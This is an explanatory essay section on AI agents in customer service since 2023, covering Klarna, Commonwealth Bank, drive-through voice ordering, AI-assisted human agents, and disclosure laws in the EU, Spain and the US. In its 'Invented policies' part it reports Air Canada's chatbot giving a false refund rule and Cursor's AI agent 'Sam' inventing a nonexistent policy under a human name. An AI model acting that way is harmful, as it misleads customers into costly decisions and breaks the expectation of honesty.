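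Personal agents, which can act on a user's behalf for days, will be a harder test. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up an account with one of these, Meta's Muse, in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). OpenAI's agents, Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things without being asked. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reports that on December 2 OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month.

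These agents take far more initiative than Clippy did, and people are signing up for them. Users choose which accounts to connect, so they have at least agreed to the kind of help they will get. But setting up an account takes a few minutes and shows only that someone was interested. Clippy also amused people at first, and most of the Muse accounts were only weeks old when Meta announced the figure.

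Like the successes, the failures are not representative. Journalists write about a $700 pin that stopped working or a false headline on millions of phones. They seldom write about AI features that people use without much thought, such as searching for a word in their own photos, or about features that almost nobody notices. A list of famous cases will therefore overrepresent products that made people angry compared with those that bored them.

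## AI agents in customer service since 2023

Since 2023, many companies have used AI agents, which are chat or voice systems built on a language model, to talk to customers in place of employees. Customers can describe a problem in their own words, which avoids one of the worst faults of phone menus. But a customer with a wrong bill has to use whatever service the company offers, while someone who doesn't want Copilot can ignore it. Most of the figures on how well these agents work come from the companies that use them.

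### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, made the best-known claims about AI agents in customer service. In February 2024 it announced that its chatbot was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time employees, Fortune (2024) reported. *Klarna*, a web page by OpenAI, which supplied the language model, lists results from the first month: the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents.

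If the figures are right, customers accepted Klarna's AI service agent. The fall in repeat inquiries is the most encouraging figure, because many people who hadn't got an answer would have asked again. The equal satisfaction is less impressive than it looks. Julie Geller, an analyst quoted by CX Dive, says the AI takes the numerous simple requests and leaves the difficult ones to human agents. People with difficult problems tend to be less satisfied whoever answers, so the human agents might have scored higher than the AI on the same simple questions.

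The comparison with 700 employees also suggests that the chats were simple. If 700 people shared 2.3 million chats a month, each would handle about 150 per working day, or about one every three minutes. Employees could keep up that pace by handling several chats at once, but not if many customers had complicated disputes.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that his cost-cutting had gone too far. He said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). He wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person. Klarna had started to recruit service agents who could log in from home when they wanted to work.

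This was a small change, though many people took it as an admission that the AI had failed. The trial began with two agents, and Siemiatkowski hoped such recruits would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna employed through outside companies, not the AI assistant. Klarna had never stopped using human agents. Its own workforce shrank from about 5,500 in 2022 to below 3,000 in 2025, which Computer Weekly attributes to Klarna not replacing staff who left. But many of its service agents worked for contractors, so those numbers are a poor measure of how many service jobs the assistant took over.

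Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, was harsher, telling CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle more complicated questions. She called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment" and suspected that it had wanted to look efficient before going public. Her account is compatible with Klarna's satisfaction scores, because the average can stay level if the assistant satisfies most people with simple questions and infuriates a minority with unusual ones.

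The savings are harder to judge. Klarna first expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024, and its filing for the share sale put the actual savings at $39 million, which The Information thought "pitifully small" after so much publicity. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the assistant had saved $60 million and was doing the work of 853 people. He compared this with 700 at the start of the year, although the earlier filing had already said more than 800. Klarna's total spending on customer service and operations did not simply fall:

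| Quarter | Customer service and operations costs |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | $57 million |
| Third quarter of 2024 | $42 million |
| First quarter of 2025 | $51 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $50 million |

Klarna's customer service costs fell 11% between the two first quarters and rose 19% between the two third quarters. Klarna had 32% more active users in the third quarter of 2025 than a year before, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. Klarna prefers to quote the cost per transaction, which dropped from $0.32 to $0.19 between early 2023 and early 2025. The assistant can't have caused all of that drop, because it wasn't available for most of the first year of that period.

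Klarna has kept both the assistant and the human agents. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which its board signed in February 2026, describes the assistant as available around the clock in more than 25 markets. A customer can ask for a human agent or a callback if the assistant "cannot resolve an issue". Unless the customer decides whether the assistant has failed, this is a little weaker than Siemiatkowski's promise of a person for anyone who wants one. Customers with suggestions can also talk to an AI version of Siemiatkowski. After chats and calls, Klarna asks customers whether it solved their problem and whether they were satisfied, so it does try to measure its resolution rate.

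Klarna reported 122 million active users in its latest results, for the third quarter of 2026, 7% more than a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). Customers have evidently not left in large numbers. But this growth is weak evidence that they like the assistant, because people choose Klarna at checkout to pay later, and most of them probably never contact customer service. On the day of those results, Klarna gave a small group of users a new assistant that can also help with shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026).

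In *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (Gibson, 2026), Eric Keller of Gartner recommends starting with problems that a chatbot has been shown to solve, because few customers will try it again after it fails them. Klarna's experience fits this advice. The company seems to have found those problems in its first month and then overestimated how many others its chatbot could solve.

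### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its staff's union that it would cut 90 jobs. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its customer inquiry line. The bot answered and sorted incoming calls. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports that the bank said the bot had reduced calls to staff by 2,000 a week.

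The staff gave a different account. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were increasing, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. On August 21 the bank reversed its decision. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) quotes the bank's admission that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The 45 employees could stay, move to another job or take a payment to leave, and the union says the bank promised them an apology.

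The bank and the union may both have been right about the calls, because a bot can handle 2,000 calls a week that staff would otherwise have taken while the total number of calls rises for another reason, such as a change in interest rates. The union reports that managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase would last for months.

But the bank's own figure hardly justified the cuts. If 45 full-time employees shared 2,000 calls a week, each would take about 44, which leaves about 50 minutes per call in a 38-hour week. Unless the calls were extraordinarily long or the employees also did a lot of other work, 2,000 fewer calls a week would have freed far fewer than 45 people.

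This dispute was about staffing, though newspapers often list it among examples of customers rejecting AI. The bank did not say it would remove the bot, and neither side published figures on what callers thought of it. If the cuts had gone ahead, callers would probably have waited longer for a person and might well have blamed the bot.

### Ordering at the drive-through

Fast-food chains have tried voice AI at the drive-through. McDonald's began testing a system from IBM in 2021 and used it at more than 100 American restaurants. In June 2024 the company told restaurant owners it would end the test by late July. Customers had posted videos of the system's mistakes, including one in which it kept adding chicken nuggets while two passengers begged it to stop. A stock analyst had estimated in 2022 that the system got a little over 80% of orders right, while McDonald's wanted 95%. The company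 said it still expected voice ordering to be part of its future.

Taco Bell put voice AI in more than 500 restaurants, where it took about two million orders. In August 2025 its head of technology, Dane Mathews, told The Wall Street Journal that the company was reconsidering where to use the system. He said it sometimes disappointed him and sometimes really surprised him, and he thought a busy restaurant with a long line of cars might do better with a person taking orders. By then many people had watched a video of a customer ordering 18,000 cups of water. Other chains kept using voice AI. Wendy's, which built its system with Google, said in early 2025 that it planned to use the system in 500 to 600 restaurants by the end of that year.

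Presto Automation, which sold voice ordering to several American chains, disclosed in 2023 that workers in places such as the Philippines assisted with more than 70% of orders. Customers didn't know they were taking part in something like a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person does some or all of a machine's work. Because of this help, a chain's accuracy figures may be a poor measure of what the software could do alone.

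Machines have difficulty pleasing customers at the drive-through. On the phone, even an unreliable machine can save time when the queue for a person is long. At the drive-through, an employee with a headset is already nearby and takes an order about as fast as the machine, so the machine would have to succeed almost every time just to serve customers as well. Customers benefit only indirectly, if the employee uses the time to prepare food faster or if the chain lowers its prices. But a failure does them little harm, because the same employee can take over within seconds. That may be why people mostly reacted with funny videos instead of lawsuits.

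### Invented policies

An AI service agent can do more harm by confidently giving a wrong answer than by failing to understand the question. Callers usually notice when a phone menu gets their request wrong, but a customer who reads a clear, polite but incorrect explanation of a refund policy has no reason to doubt it.

In the most famous case, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight after his grandmother died in November 2022. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the chatbot told him that people who had already traveled could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare "within 90 days" of the date it issued the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" linked to a page that said the opposite, but Moffatt didn't open it. He bought his ticket, applied for the reduction and learned from employees that Air Canada did not give it retroactively.

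Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the two fares. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024) treats the dispute as a small claim about a refund. Air Canada argued that he had not followed the proper procedure. In its decision of February 14, 2024, the tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" (Law360). *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal held that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

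The airline's best argument was that the correct rule was one click away. According to Business Law Today, the tribunal rejected it because a customer can't be expected to check one part of a company's website against another. That seems right, since a chatbot would save customers no time if they had to check everything it told them.

The Moffatt ruling is famous but fairly narrow. It came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, and the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) calls it an incremental development of the law. The chatbot may not have used a language model. Moffatt used it in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and according to Mondaq, the tribunal defined the chatbot only as an "automated system". Its advice could have been a badly written sentence that an employee had stored years earlier.

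It also took Moffatt about fifteen months from buying the ticket to win $650.88. Most people would have given up, and the airline would have kept the money. This looks like the hassle costs that Dukes and Zhu describe, but there is no sign that Air Canada intended it, and a company has little reason to want a chatbot that promises refunds.

The second well-known case did involve a language model. In April 2025, programmers who used Cursor, an AI code editor, found that it logged them out when they switched computers. One of them wrote to the company and got a reply from "Sam" saying that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. Sam was an AI service agent, the policy did not exist, and a technical fault had caused the logouts. Other users read the reply online and said they were canceling. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, apologized on Reddit, and the company said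 it would label emails written by AI.

Cursor's customers objected to the policy, which was an ordinary mistake of poor customer support. They can hardly have objected to AI itself, since they pay for an AI product and use it all day. But Sam's human name made the mistake worse. An employee who writes to a customer about a new policy has presumably heard about it from someone, so customers had reason to believe Sam. If they had known Sam was a machine, they might have asked for confirmation before canceling. Disclosing the AI would have done Cursor less harm than hiding it did.

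### AI behind the employee

Companies can also use a language model to help employees, so that customers still talk to a person. In the best-known study of this, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sold business software. The company introduced an AI system gradually, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting.

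The system had learned from earlier chats which replies tended to work, especially those of the best agents. While a customer typed, it suggested replies on the agent's screen. The agent could send a suggestion, change it or ignore it, and the customer saw only what the agent sent.

Agents with the system solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, about a third in an early version of the paper, and the quality of their work also improved. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little, perhaps because they accepted suggestions worse than what they would have written themselves. Customers wrote more politely to agents who had the system and asked for a manager less often.

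Customers were therefore happier with service that came partly from a machine. The usual complaints didn't apply, since they didn't have to get past the AI or repeat an account number, and a human agent could reject bad suggestions, so they didn't have to work out whether an answer was invented. But the customers didn't know about the AI, so the study can't show whether they would have minded it. The results are also from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and the system used an early model from the same family as GPT-3. Later models write much better suggestions, which might help experienced agents more or make companies more tempted to do without agents.

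More recent evidence comes from businesses and is less careful. Advisers at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now they type a request to an AI tool. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), the company's AI tools cut the time its advisers spend on a case by 64%. Customers wait less and give up nothing in exchange, though much of the time saved may come from replacing the old screens, which L'Oréal could have done without AI.

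Ratings fell in the randomized experiment on Taobao, where customers dealt with the AI first. In the software company's chats, a person decided when to use the AI. The two studies differ in country, company and model, so the contrast is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if customers care about who is in charge of the conversation.

Companies can use AI to talk to customers and to help human agents at the same time. Leggett thinks some of Klarna's savings probably came from AI that made its human agents faster. If so, "the work of 853 people" includes both chats with a machine and chats with a better-equipped person, and customers' satisfaction with one kind can't be used to judge their satisfaction with the other.

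### Laws on disclosure and reaching a person

Legislators have taken up two complaints about automated service, that customers aren't told they are dealing with a machine and that they can't reach a person. The European Union's AI Act addresses the first. From August 2, 2026, companies that supply AI systems meant to talk to people must design them so that people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. A voice agent that sounds human would have to disclose that it is AI. Complying costs little, but the experiments on sales calls suggest that disclosure can reduce sales.

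The AI Act's disclosure rule does not give customers a right to a human agent. A customer with a wrong charge on her bill would learn that she was talking to a machine but might still have no way to reach a person. Disclosure also doesn't fix the complaint that people most often ranked first in the poll for Parloa, which was that the bot didn't understand them (Tangermann, 2026, *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*).

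Spain's customer service law, passed in December 2025, covers providers of basic services, such as energy, water, transport and telecommunications, and large companies in other industries. A customer who asks for a person must get one, and companies may not rely on automated systems alone. They must also answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. Companies have until the end of December 2026 to adapt, so it is too early to know whether customers are better off.

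Spain's right to speak to a person and its limit on waiting times would each be easy to get around without the other. If there were no limit on waiting, a company could put everyone who asks for a person in an hour-long queue, and most callers would go back to the machine. A company could meet a waiting limit alone by having a machine answer every call immediately.

American proposals have made less progress. In August 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates banks and lenders, said it planned a rule that would let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but it had not issued one when the administration changed in January 2025. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in July 2025, would require companies to tell callers where an agent is and whether the company is using AI, and to transfer them to a person in the United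 States on request. It would also deny federal grants and loans to companies that move their call centers abroad. The bill would protect American jobs as well as callers, who may not care which country an agent is in if the agent can approve a refund.

The main objection to such laws is that they raise costs, which customers may end up paying. This is correct but incomplete. If a call to an employee costs $5, and a right to speak to a person leads 20 more of every 100 customers to do so, the company's costs rise by about $1 per customer. A three-minute limit on waiting adds more, because calls arrive unpredictably and the company has to employ enough people for its busy hours, even if some have little to do at quieter times.

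But only part of that dollar is a new cost. Without the law, some of the 20 would have spent time struggling with the machine, and some would have given up a refund that the company owed them. The law moves those losses back to the company. Others would have got the same answer from the machine just as fast, so the extra $5 spent on them is wasted. A company can reduce that waste by building a machine that people choose to use even when they can easily reach a person.
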